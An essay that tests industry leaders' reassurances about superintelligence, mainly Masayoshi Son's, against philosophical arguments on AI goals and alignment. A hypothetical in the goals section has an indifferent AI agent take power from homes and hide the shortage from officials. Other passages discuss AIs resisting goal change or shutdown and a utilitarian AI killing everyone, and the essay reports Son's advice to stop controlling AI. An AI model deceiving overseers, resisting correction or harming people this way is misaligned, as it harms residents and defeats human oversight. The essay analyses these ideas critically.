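# Industry leaders' reassurances about superintelligence: do the arguments hold?

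## What industry leaders have said about living with superintelligence

Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every kind of thinking. Some speakers call it artificial superintelligence (ASI) to distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or beat people at most tasks, but not by such a wide margin. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, though several companies are openly trying to. Critics fear that people could not control such a system and might not survive it. Some of the executives and investors behind the effort have replied with public reassurances that superintelligence will not harm or displace people, giving a reason for each.

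Industry leaders repeatedly give four reasons for reassurance: a smarter mind will be kinder, an AI will not need the things people need, it will keep people much as people keep pets, or people will merge with it. Each is an argument, though often a very short one, so readers can write out its premises and check them. This is worth doing because the leaders sometimes make these claims to the people who run countries.

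### The meeting in Seoul

On 5 December 2025 Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and a major backer of OpenAI, met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul to talk about artificial superintelligence (ASI). According to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*, Son told Lee that AI would become 10,000 times smarter than people, and that the same factor separates a human brain from a goldfish's. This time "we will become fish", he said, and AI would take the place of humans. He compared the relationship to the one between people and their pets, saying "We try to make them happy." He added that nobody should worry about being eaten, because people do not need to eat their pets and "ASI does not eat protein" either.

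Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now". He asked whether ASI could win the Nobel Prize in Literature, which the South Korean novelist Han Kang had won the year before, and said he did not think this would be desirable. Son thought it would win. In Financial News' account, *Masayoshi Son* (2025), Lee thought ASI would probably win the scientific prizes but hesitated over literature.

Another of Son's remarks that day got less attention but probably matters more. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5* quotes him as saying that, since AI will be 10,000 times smarter than humans, "we need to move beyond the idea of controlling, teaching, and managing AI" and think about living in harmony with it. Son was advising a head of government, and his advice depends on the reassurance that a vastly superior AI will treat people as a fond owner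 treats a pet. Giving up on control would do little harm if that is true, but if it might not be, giving up on control is about the worst thing a government could do.

The officials at the meeting included Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister for science and technology, Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, and the president's chief of staff, policy chief and aides for AI, economic growth and public relations, according to Financial News. Rene Haas, who runs the British chip designer Arm, also attended. SoftBank owns about 90 per cent of Arm. Jiji Press's *SoftBank Group Chief Son Meets with S. Korean Pres. Lee* (2025) gives the agenda as cooperation on AI and semiconductors, plus investment in infrastructure. Lee wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers and to make AI as widely available as water and sewerage. He thanked Son for help during the country's trade negotiations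 with the United States and asked him to act as a bridge to Japan. The two sides were also due to conclude an agreement on training AI specialists.

Lee had some reason to listen to Son. The Asia Business Daily reports that Son visited Kim Dae-jung, then president-elect, during the financial crisis of 1998 and urged him to build the recovery on high-speed internet, which Kim did. Son has raised themes such as online games and the "Internet of Things" with most South Korean presidents since. His good advice on broadband is some evidence that he judges technology well, but it is much weaker evidence about how a mind unlike any that exists would treat people.

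### Son's position before and after

The figure of 10,000 is Son's own choice, not a measurement. At SoftBank's annual shareholders' meeting in June 2024, he said he had decided for himself that ASI meant 10,000 times human intelligence, and that nobody else had put a number on it. According to the Japanese transcript of the meeting, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), he added that 100 would do as well, because even a genius could not compete with either. On other occasions he has said 1,000. The exact number matters little, because Son's claim is that people would be completely outmatched. This raises the stakes of every reassurance he gives, since people who can't resist a system have to depend on its goals.

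Son has also changed whom he compares to goldfish. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he asked a conference in Tokyo in October 2023, "Do you want to be a goldfish?", referring to people who refuse to use AI. His listeners could avoid that fate by adopting the technology, which companies in Son's portfolio were selling. In Seoul two years later, he compared everyone to goldfish.

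The idea of AI as a partner is older than either. Son told a telecoms congress in Barcelona in 2017 that computers would exceed human intelligence within 30 years. Fortune (2017) reported that when asked whether this was dangerous, he said AI would be a risk "if we misuse it" and could be a partner to people who used it properly.

On 3 February 2025, ten months before the Seoul meeting, Son shared a stage in Tokyo with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Claire Lee and Oliver Hotham (2025), writing for the news agency AFP, report that a joint venture to sell advanced AI to businesses was announced at that session. *Meeting with Mr. SON Masayoshi and Mr. Sam Altman* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025) confirms that the two men also met Japan's prime minister that day. Son had therefore combined a public talk about AI, a business deal and a meeting with a head of government before he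 did so in Seoul.

Son's June 2025 letter to SoftBank's shareholders, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo* (2025), is mostly about his plan to make SoftBank the world's leading "ASI platform provider". Near the end he writes that superintelligence is not enough without compassion and kindness, and that an AI that surpassed humans but lacked empathy could pose significant risks. He then writes, "I do not, however, believe AI is that foolish." The reason he gives is that humanity created and nurtured AI, so AI should live alongside people as a partner.

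Much of Son's argument depends on the word "foolish", which implies that not caring about people is a kind of stupidity that a sufficiently intelligent system would not have. But a few lines earlier he had treated kindness as separate from intelligence, something that somebody has to add. He can't rely on both views, because nobody would need to add kindness if it came with intelligence. If somebody does have to add it, the system's intelligence is no reason to be confident that they have succeeded.

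By the following summer he had moved towards the second view, or at least its vocabulary. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) wrote that ASI "cannot just be high intelligence" and that it "must" support humanity's evolution and operate "in harmony with human reason and morality". SoftBank Group repeats the point on its website, in *Message from Chairman & CEO*. "Must" can express a requirement ("the bridge must carry forty tonnes") or a confident inference ("she must be home by now"), and Son's sentence reads more naturally as a requirement. A requirement is sensible, but it gives no reason to expect that anybody will meet it, and the letter does not describe how SoftBank or its partners would check.

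That same month, Son told CNBC that superintelligence might be only about two years away. According to Asianet Newsable, he added that AI itself would build OpenAI's next model because human engineers would no longer be smart enough. If so, human supervisors would have to check whether a system they do not fully understand is in harmony with human morality.

The 2026 letter also describes ASI as "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution". This is hard to reconcile with Son's goldfish comparison. A tool belongs to its user and a colleague is roughly an equal, whereas a goldfish has no say in what happens to it. Son may think the relationship will pass through these stages in turn, but he has not said so. Some listeners may find the word "tool" comforting, but it does not describe the situation he laid out for Lee.

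### The warning in Kyoto

On 4 October 2026, Son spoke at an event in Kyoto beside Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. He said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries would have to build trust to control the threat. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he said. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) relays these quotes from a Bloomberg report, which called the remark uncharacteristic and connected it with recent security breaches by AI models.

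This statement does not retract what he had told Lee ten months earlier, because the two are about different dangers. "In the wrong hands" describes misuse, in which a criminal group or a hostile government obtains a powerful AI and the AI does what they ask. The reassurances are about an AI that acts on bad goals of its own, which would be dangerous whoever held it. Someone could consistently believe that superintelligence will be gentle by nature and that it would be disastrous for a hostile government to get hold of one. The two beliefs are in some tension, though, because an AI wise enough to be kind might be expected to refuse a cruel order.

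One account of the speech makes it less certain that Son was warning about misuse. In *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Bu (2026) reports Son as saying that nations can no longer risk confronting each other because powerful AI models pose a far more serious threat than conflict among humans. He could equally have meant the models themselves or their use as weapons. Misuse still seems more likely, because his explicit warning is about whose hands AI ends up in and he had already framed the risk as misuse in 2017.

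In a podcast with the investment firm Blackstone that month, Son disagreed with the idea of slowing down. The interviewer had cited OpenAI's own admission that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Wallstreetcn's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* (2026) reports that Son argued technical progress is itself the solution. He compared AI to the car, which society made safe enough with rules about drinking, red lights and which side of the road to use. He said people must teach AI agents what is bad and build agents with kind hearts, which would be smarter and would not do immoral things. nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), a short English digest of a Son interview, gives the same advice about rules and "good" agents.

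The comparison with cars is flawed because traffic rules apply to drivers, who understand them and can be caught breaking them. Nobody has had to write rules for machines a thousand times more intelligent than the people enforcing them. The advice to teach AI agents right from wrong is more promising, but it is close to the opposite of what Son told Lee in Seoul, when he said teaching was one of the things to move beyond.

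### The four reassurances and who has made them

Son is unusual in having offered some version of all four reassurances within twelve months. The table gives a dated example of each.

| Reassurance | Speaker and date | The claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smarter mind will be kinder | Masayoshi Son, 27 June 2025 | AI without empathy would be a risk, but AI is not "that foolish" | SoftBank Group |
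| AI will not need what people need | Masayoshi Son, 5 December 2025 | "ASI does not eat protein" | RTÉ |
| AI will keep people as pets | Masayoshi Son, 5 December 2025 | People try to make their pets happy, and ASI will stand to people as people stand to pets | RTÉ |
| People will merge with AI | Masayoshi Son, 24 June 2026 | With ASI people can "overcome our limits and evolve further" | Son |

Other industry leaders have made claims similar to Son's. Elon Musk has compared the future position of humans to that of chimpanzees, and Altman has written an essay in favour of a merger between people and machines. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* also reports Son telling an audience not to worry because humans will evolve via superintelligence, which is at least clearly meant to reassure. His claim is milder than Altman's, since a person can evolve with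 the help of a technology, as people arguably did with writing, without merging with it.

In his sentence about foolishness (first row), Son, an investor, says clearly enough that smarter means kinder, but he hardly argues for it. The developed arguments for this view come from moral philosophers, particularly those who think there are moral truths that a good enough reasoner would discover.

The four claims are somewhat at odds. Someone who has merged with an AI is not its pet, and an AI that is kind by nature would be safe whether or not it needed anything that people need. A defender could reasonably answer that the claims are alternatives and only one has to be right. Several independent routes to safety make a better case than one, provided that each has some real chance of working. But listeners should then judge each claim on its own merits rather than take confidence from the number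 of claims.

### Goals, means and alignment

Most of the dispute is about what a superintelligence would want. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI to pursue what its makers or humanity intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. For someone saving to buy a house, money is an instrumental goal, and they would stop caring about it if houses were free. An AI "wants" an outcome in this sense if its behaviour reliably steers towards that outcome, whether or not it has feelings.

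Two claims about goals lie behind most of the objections to the reassurances. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave both of them their names.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, an AI's high intelligence does not by itself guarantee that the AI cares about people.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems and one whose goal was to make paper clips would both do better with more electricity and worse if somebody switched them off.

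Neither claim is a prediction of disaster. Orthogonality is about what is possible, so developers may still build systems with good goals, perhaps without much difficulty. Instrumental convergence is a tendency, which other things that an AI cares about could outweigh. An AI with a strong enough final goal of leaving people unharmed would not take their electricity, however useful it might be. But the two claims mean that a reassurance must include a reason to expect either that an AI will have good final goals or that an AI with indifferent ones would still leave people alone as it seeks the means to achieve them.

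### A test for each argument

Three questions help in assessing each reassurance. What does the argument assume? How does that assumption lead to human safety? If the argument works, does it show that safety is possible, likely or assured?

Short public statements most often blur the last question, which is whether safety is possible, likely or assured. Safety is possible if there is some coherent way for things to go well, likely if the evidence favours that outcome over the alternatives, and assured if no realistic course of events leads to the harm. Almost everyone in the debate grants that safety is possible, including most of the researchers working towards it, so an argument that shows only this gives a reason to work on the problem but no reason to relax. How much more a listener should want depends on the stakes. If nobody could reverse the outcome, even "likely" leaves a lot to worry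 about, just as a 90 per cent chance of safety would be alarming for an airliner.

Son's remark about protein makes a convenient worked example, because it is so short. In fairness to him it was partly a joke, and it had a job to do in context. He had just told Lee that people would become fish, and people eat fish. Still, he offered it as a reason not to worry, and written out in full it would run like this:

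1. A superintelligence will not need to eat people.
2. Whatever does not need to eat people will not harm them.
3. So a superintelligence will not harm people.

The assumption in the first line is true. Computers run on electricity, and nothing suggests that a more intelligent one would have a use for meat.

Son's argument depends on its second line, which he left unspoken and which is flawed. "It will not eat us" does not imply "it will not harm us", because eating is only one reason for harming something, and among humans it is often not the main one. People poison rats that they have no intention of eating, and engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir drown the ants in it without giving them a thought. The victims in such cases are in the way, competing for something, or beneath notice. Instrumental convergence suggests why people might end up in a similar position with an AI, which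 would have uses for land, materials and power whatever its final goal was. Son's own plans for the AI of the next few years give some idea of how much power it could use. His 2026 letter describes a site in Ohio with 10 gigawatts of generating capacity and a 10-gigawatt data centre, and a further 5 gigawatts of data centres in France.

A little arithmetic shows how much the remark contributes. Suppose that there are several separate ways in which a superintelligence might come to harm people, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and suppose for simplicity that they are independent. The chance of avoiding all of them is

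(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Son is surely right that there is no chance of an AI harming people in order to eat them. No serious critic had suggested otherwise, however, so his point does not change the estimate of overall risk. To change it, he would have to address another way AI could harm people, such as by competing with them for resources or as a side effect of some large project.

On the third question, the remark does give assurance, but only against being eaten. It does not change the probability of any other kind of harm.

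A defender can try to repair the argument by strengthening its first premise to say that a superintelligence will not need anything that people need. This would support the conclusion about safety much better because it removes competition as a motive, though a superintelligence could still do harm by accident or indifference. But the stronger premise is no longer obviously true, since people need electricity, land and water, and data centres already use all three. The defender would have to argue more carefully that an AI could get what it needs elsewhere, or that it would want so little of what people have that taking it would not be worth the trouble. Either claim would need evidence about quantities and costs.

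## The argument that greater intelligence brings better values

The idea that wisdom and goodness go together is far older than computing. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates holds that nobody does wrong knowingly, which would make every bad act a kind of mistake. Son's remark that AI is not "that foolish" fits this tradition, whether or not he had it in mind. *Solace* makes the claim more explicitly, comparing AI with exceptionally gifted children and concluding that "smarter systems lean toward kindness and fairness". The paper's author advises on AI and reports that earlier work reached Microsoft, the US government and the G7. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports a related claim from Musk, who expects a curious superintelligence to find humanity interesting.

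None of these statements comes with much of an argument. To show that people would be safe, "smarter means kinder" needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. They favour the survival and freedom of human beings.

Each premise has serious defenders, but the argument works only if all four are true. If a listener gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming those before it hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The remaining 59 per cent is the chance that intelligence alone would not make an AI safe. The chance of disaster could be lower, because developers might make an AI safe by some other means.

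### Whether there are moral truths for a machine to find

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Realists often compare ethics with mathematics. They think cruelty was wrong before anybody objected to it, just as 17 was prime before anybody could count. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values, much as two civilisations would agree about primes.

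Many philosophers reject the comparison. Some think that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe anything, but they need not think that all moral views are equally good. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is sceptical of realism, writes in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that he still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who is as sure as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong and thinks that adding "it is true that" contributes little beyond emphasis. AI research seems unlikely to settle this dispute, so a reassurance that depends on realism is at least as uncertain as realism itself.

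If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would plausibly be good at finding them. Even Bostrom (2003), the best-known critic of the whole argument, wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. That qualification is important because a brilliant reasoner that cannot suffer might not fully grasp why suffering is bad. People also could not easily tell a moral discovery from an error. Mathematicians can check a surprising proof line by line, but there is no agreed way to check a surprising moral conclusion.

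The best-known argument that reasoning improves moral views comes from the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer compared reason to an escalator, because people who step onto it cannot decide beforehand where they will get off. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "Because it suits me" does not persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that would hold for anyone in their position. Once they accept such reasons within their village, they find it awkward to explain why the same reasons should not also apply to the next village, to foreigners or, Singer argued, to other species. Pinker adopted the metaphor in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and counted the growth of reasoning among the causes of a long decline in violence.

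There is probably a good deal of truth in this for human beings. But the people Singer describes already care about somebody and must answer to their neighbours, and a superintelligence might do neither. Logic does lead a reasoner towards the thought "I am no more important than anyone else", but that thought is consistent with caring about no one, since giving every person's welfare a weight of zero is also impartial. Reasoning seems able to extend existing concern to more people, but it is much less clear that it can create concern where there is none.

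### Whether knowing what is right would move it to act

If a superintelligence knew exactly what is right, whether it acted accordingly would depend on how moral judgement relates to motivation. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. If a man says he ought to visit his sick father but feels no motivation to go, an internalist concludes that he does not really believe it. An externalist thinks he may well believe it and not care, because motivation comes from a separate desire to do right, which most people have and some lack.

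The reassurance depends on internalism. If externalism is correct, a machine could know every moral truth without being motivated to act on any of them. Häggström similarly identifies three claims the optimist needs: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and learning it compels the agent to comply. He calls the combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

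The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, contrasts two views of how values relate to reason. For David Hume, values are independent of reason, so a system could value anything at all, however rational it was. For Immanuel Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would bring a morality explosion, and the resulting systems would be "supermoral as well as superintelligent".

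Chalmers lists ways this argument could fail. A system could be intelligent without being rational. Kant's "rationality" might be a special kind that already includes morality, and a clever machine need not have it. Even if intelligence does constrain values, it might not push them in a moral direction. Chalmers sympathizes with Hume, though he says he cannot be certain. He adds that if the Kantian view is right, designers would find it harder to fix the values of later systems, because a more intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. The view's supporters seldom mention this drawback, but *Against Coercion* accepts it. The paper holds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

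Another weakness of internalism as reassurance is that it implies only that a moral judgement moves an agent "at least somewhat". Most people who sincerely believe they should give more to charity still don't. For the reassurance to hold, a superintelligent system's moral judgements would have to motivate it strongly enough to outweigh its other motives.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not determine values. By "intelligence" he means something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A reasoner can use that skill to pursue any goal, which is the basis of his orthogonality thesis. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two perpendicular axes does not limit its position on the other.

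Decision theory gives this a precise form. An ideally rational agent picks the act *a* that maximises

Σₒ P(o | a) U(o)

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes. P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to an outcome if it performs the act, and the utility function, U(o), is how much the agent values that outcome. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and thinks of more acts to compare. Neither improvement determines what U should be.

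Suppose two AI systems each manage the electricity supply of a cold region in winter while running a large computation to prove a theorem. They share every belief, and both give a proof 100 points. Agent A ignores harm to residents, while Agent B subtracts 1,000 points if residents come to harm.

| Act | Chance of a proof | Chance of harm to residents | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
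|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take power from homes | 0.90 | 0.30 | 90 | −210 |
| Share power with homes | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 50 |
| Take power and hide the shortage from officials | 0.99 | 0.40 | 99 | −301 |
| Run the computation at night | 0.95 | 0.001 | 95 | 94 |

At first the agents think of only the top two acts, and A takes the power while B shares it. When both become more intelligent, they also discover the bottom two. B, the well-disposed agent, becomes safer because B moves the computation to the night, which cuts the risk to residents from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A, the indifferent agent, becomes more dangerous because A hides the shortage, which raises the risk from 30 per cent to 40 per cent.

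A does not act out of ignorance or malice toward the residents. It knows how cold the houses will get and what moral philosophers would say about that, and it would answer an ethics exam the same way B would. It also knows about the harmless option but rejects it to gain four points.

The same example shows why weak internalism is not enough. If A's moral knowledge motivates it slightly, so that it subtracts 5 points for harm, hiding the shortage is worth 97 and running at night about 95, so A still hides the shortage. Its choice changes only when the penalty exceeds about 10 points.

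Häggström uses Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips to explain why a superintelligent AI might not replace a poor goal with a better one. If the AI considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it has to compare the two by the only standard it has, the number of paper clips. By that standard, switching to ecosystems is nearly always worse. Bostrom calls the tendency to keep one's final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent has a reason to keep them because its future self will otherwise stop working towards them.

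There are exceptions. Bostrom mentions that an agent might change its goals to make its promises believable, or to save the storage space that complicated goals take up. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips if a paper-clip maximiser converts to ecology, and to destroy every clip it meets if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would convert at once, but because of a bribe and a threat rather than moral insight. In a more encouraging exception from Bostrom, one of an agent's final goals might be to become an agent motivated by compassion. Such an agent really would improve itself, but only because its designers (or luck) had already given it that goal.

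The formula arguably assumes what it is supposed to show, because it separates beliefs from values, and a Kantian denies that all minds must work this way. Chalmers notes that minds with this structure are certainly possible, but that it is not obvious that all AIs will have it, or that people do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paper-clip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that intelligence evolved to serve survival and flourishing, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

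Bostrom anticipated part of this. He gives three ways in which orthogonality could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivating beliefs, or it might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, yet searches very effectively for ways to bring about some result. The need to survive and flourish gave wolves and tapeworms values too, so the fact that evolved intelligence comes with values is little reassurance about which values a machine would have.

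### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, which both sides of the debate have sometimes forgotten. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three claims that go by this name. The weakest is that a highly intelligent AI with almost any goal is possible. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship in practice, so a friendly AI would be an extraordinary fluke. Bostrom's arguments support the weakest claim but provide very little support for the other two.

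The post reports two polls meant to find out how common the confusion was. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was reworded, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the results point in different directions, so the polls mostly show that the word "orthogonality" is unhelpful.

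The difference greatly affects how frightened people should be. Developers overwhelmingly want systems that do not kill people, and they select for that as best they can, so an AI's goals are not a random draw from all possible goals, which would very probably be incompatible with human life. The forum post offers several other reasons to expect some correlation, including that an AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also disputes the pessimism. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) lists among the flaws in Bostrom's analysis the view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement.

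Bostrom warned in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a suitably modest version of the thesis: training a system that is very good at means-ends reasoning does not *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare, the objective moral good or an aversion to power.

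That modest version still refutes Son's remark if he meant it as a guarantee. If he meant that a kind superintelligence is likely, orthogonality does not refute him, but he needs evidence of a correlation between intelligence and kindness and a reason to think it would hold far beyond human ability. The variety of jobs for which people build AI is a reason to be wary of assuming this. A short defence of the Humean view (Oxford University Press, 2015) imagines superintelligence emerging from programs for fighting wars, exploiting stock markets, proving theorems or comforting the lonely, and asks whether we should expect such different beings to want the same things.

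### The objection that the risk argument uses two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the critics are also mistaken. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they reconstruct the standard argument for danger from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means *general* intelligence, like a person's but greater. In the second, it means only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion that superintelligent AI is dangerous does not follow from the premises.

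Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Critics imagine it thinking "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill everyone to improve its chances, but not "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask why its thoughts should stop there. An ordinary Go program is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. If the improved version can consider off switches and electricity supplies, it seems arbitrary to say that it cannot also consider whether winning matters. People often do this. An adult playing a child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and lose on purpose.

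Häggström replies that the improved AlphaGo could consider the thought that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal", but would not necessarily accept it. Intelligence includes the ability to avoid false conclusions, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "utility" means the agent's own utility, the claim about killing humans is false for an agent that cares only about Go, since the number of wins stays the same. If "utility" refers to some objective standard, the agent may well agree that the claim is true and ask why it should care. Häggström admits that a related argument of his is somewhat circular. He argues that an AI that gave up paper clips for a worthier goal would never really have had paper clips as its final goal. This assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of that kind,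 which people who believe that moral truths motivate anyone who recognizes them would deny.

Cannon also presented the paper to readers of the forum LessWrong, in a thread called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* The most useful reply came from a convinced moral realist, who argued that the orthogonality thesis is about combinations of intelligence and *goals*, not combinations of intelligence and *beliefs about ethics*. An AI could therefore work out that turning the world into paper clips is wrong and keep doing it. Another participant borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Chess and suicide chess, in which players try to lose, have nearly the same rules but opposite aims, and you can't learn which one you ought to be playing by studying the board.

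Some participants offered AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a perfect reward-seeker, as proof that a superintelligence can keep a narrow goal for ever. The reply was that AIXI does not reason about its goals at all, so it cannot show what a system that did so would conclude. This seems right, but it also means a machine might be formidable without ever reflecting on its goals. The authors conceded that the risk argument may not need the premise that a superintelligence would *definitely* be out of control. Many people who worry about AI believe only that it could be.

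Müller and Cannon have shown that anyone who denies that a superintelligence would reflect on its goals needs an argument. But they offer less on what that reflection would lead to. People usually reflect on their goals in light of other things they care about, such as the child's enjoyment. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of an AI with moral insight but no moral motivation, and respond mainly by asking whether this is possible and whether such an AI would be dangerous. So the objection again raises the question of whether internalism is true.

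Redefining intelligence does not solve the problem either. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. It could, and a superintelligence in that sense would have good judgement about goals by definition. We would still need to know whether AI companies are building that kind of superintelligence, or only something that can plan, persuade and invent better than everyone on Earth. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage.

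### Petersen's argument from coherence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tries to supply the missing standard by which a machine could improve its own final goals. He begins by observing that most goals are hopelessly vague. Even "maximise paper clips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paper clip when there is no paper left to hold and nobody to use it. Programmers cannot answer all such questions beforehand, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

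This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard by which an AI corrected its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard is coherence, where the AI tries to make all its beliefs and aims fit together and treats none of them as exempt from revision. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal.

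He then argues that a coherent agent must treat its future selves as partners. He borrows an example from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street about Hortense, who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Hortense seems more like two people in conflict than one person with odd tastes.

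The boundary of the self is also blurred for software. A program can copy, split and merge, so there is no deep difference between its future self pursuing its goals and a descendant doing so. Petersen adds a step of his own by applying this reasoning to the past. An AI that aims its successors at its goals must see that its human designers aimed it at theirs, and that they inherited goals from other people. It would find no sharp line at which to stop, and would end up seeking coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

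The argument is ingenious, and unlike the Kantian one it does not need moral truths that exist independently of what anyone wants. But goals can differ greatly even if no sharp line separates them, just as day differs from night. An AI could notice that its goals shade into those of its designers, and theirs into those of all humanity, and still give less weight to goals further from its own. It could also make its aims coherent by discarding the ones that conflict, which might include human aims. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

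Petersen acknowledges that his argument does not cover an AI with a goal simple enough to need no learning. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He called his argument the best story he could come up with, and he put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His purpose was to inform how much philanthropists should spend on AI safety, and 30 per cent is high enough to affect that decision, but it is far too low to give a head of government a reason not to worry.

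### Whether moral truth would favour human beings

Even if moral truths exist and a superintelligence would find and obey them, people would be safe only if those truths favour people. Almost everyone who offers the reassurance assumes that they do, presumably because humans have so far written ethics for a world in which they had no superiors.

Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that shows how this could go wrong. Hedonistic utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one producing the most pleasure, minus suffering, whoever feels it. If that is the moral truth, a superintelligence that obeyed it perfectly would convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that optimum, so the machine's good values would lead it to kill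 everyone.

Bostrom proposed a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and gives up the other hundred billion or so galaxies. From a utilitarian point of view the loss would be tiny, but a strict maximiser would still reject it. The compromise makes sense only if people can choose the AI's values, and in that case they are protected by that choice rather than by moral truth.

Views other than utilitarianism can also lead to this conclusion. Müller and Cannon, who are sceptical about the danger, write that the claim that human extinction would be ethically best "has some arguments speaking in its favour", though they add that extinction might not involve harming anybody. The moral realist on LessWrong was "virtually certain" that the best possible world contains no humans. Chalmers observes that if an AI values human existence only as part of conscious or intelligent life in general,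 the prospects for human survival are "at best unclear". Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that some people inside AI companies already hold such views. He says utilitarians there imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

A defender can reply that these conclusions follow only from particular theories, which many philosophers reject partly because of such conclusions. Kant's ethics does better, because it forbids treating any rational being, including a human, merely as a means. Kant is also the main authority for the idea that reason motivates, so someone who accepts his whole system has grounds for both the third and fourth premises and should not multiply their probabilities as though they were independent. This is probably the most secure form of the argument. Even so, it requires Kant to be right about nearly everything, and it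 would give humans only equal standing with what might be trillions of rational machines, all of which would need physical resources to run.

Human freedom is less secure than human survival. A morality that values people's well-being, but places no separate value on their running their own lives, would allow a much wiser being to overrule them constantly for their own good.

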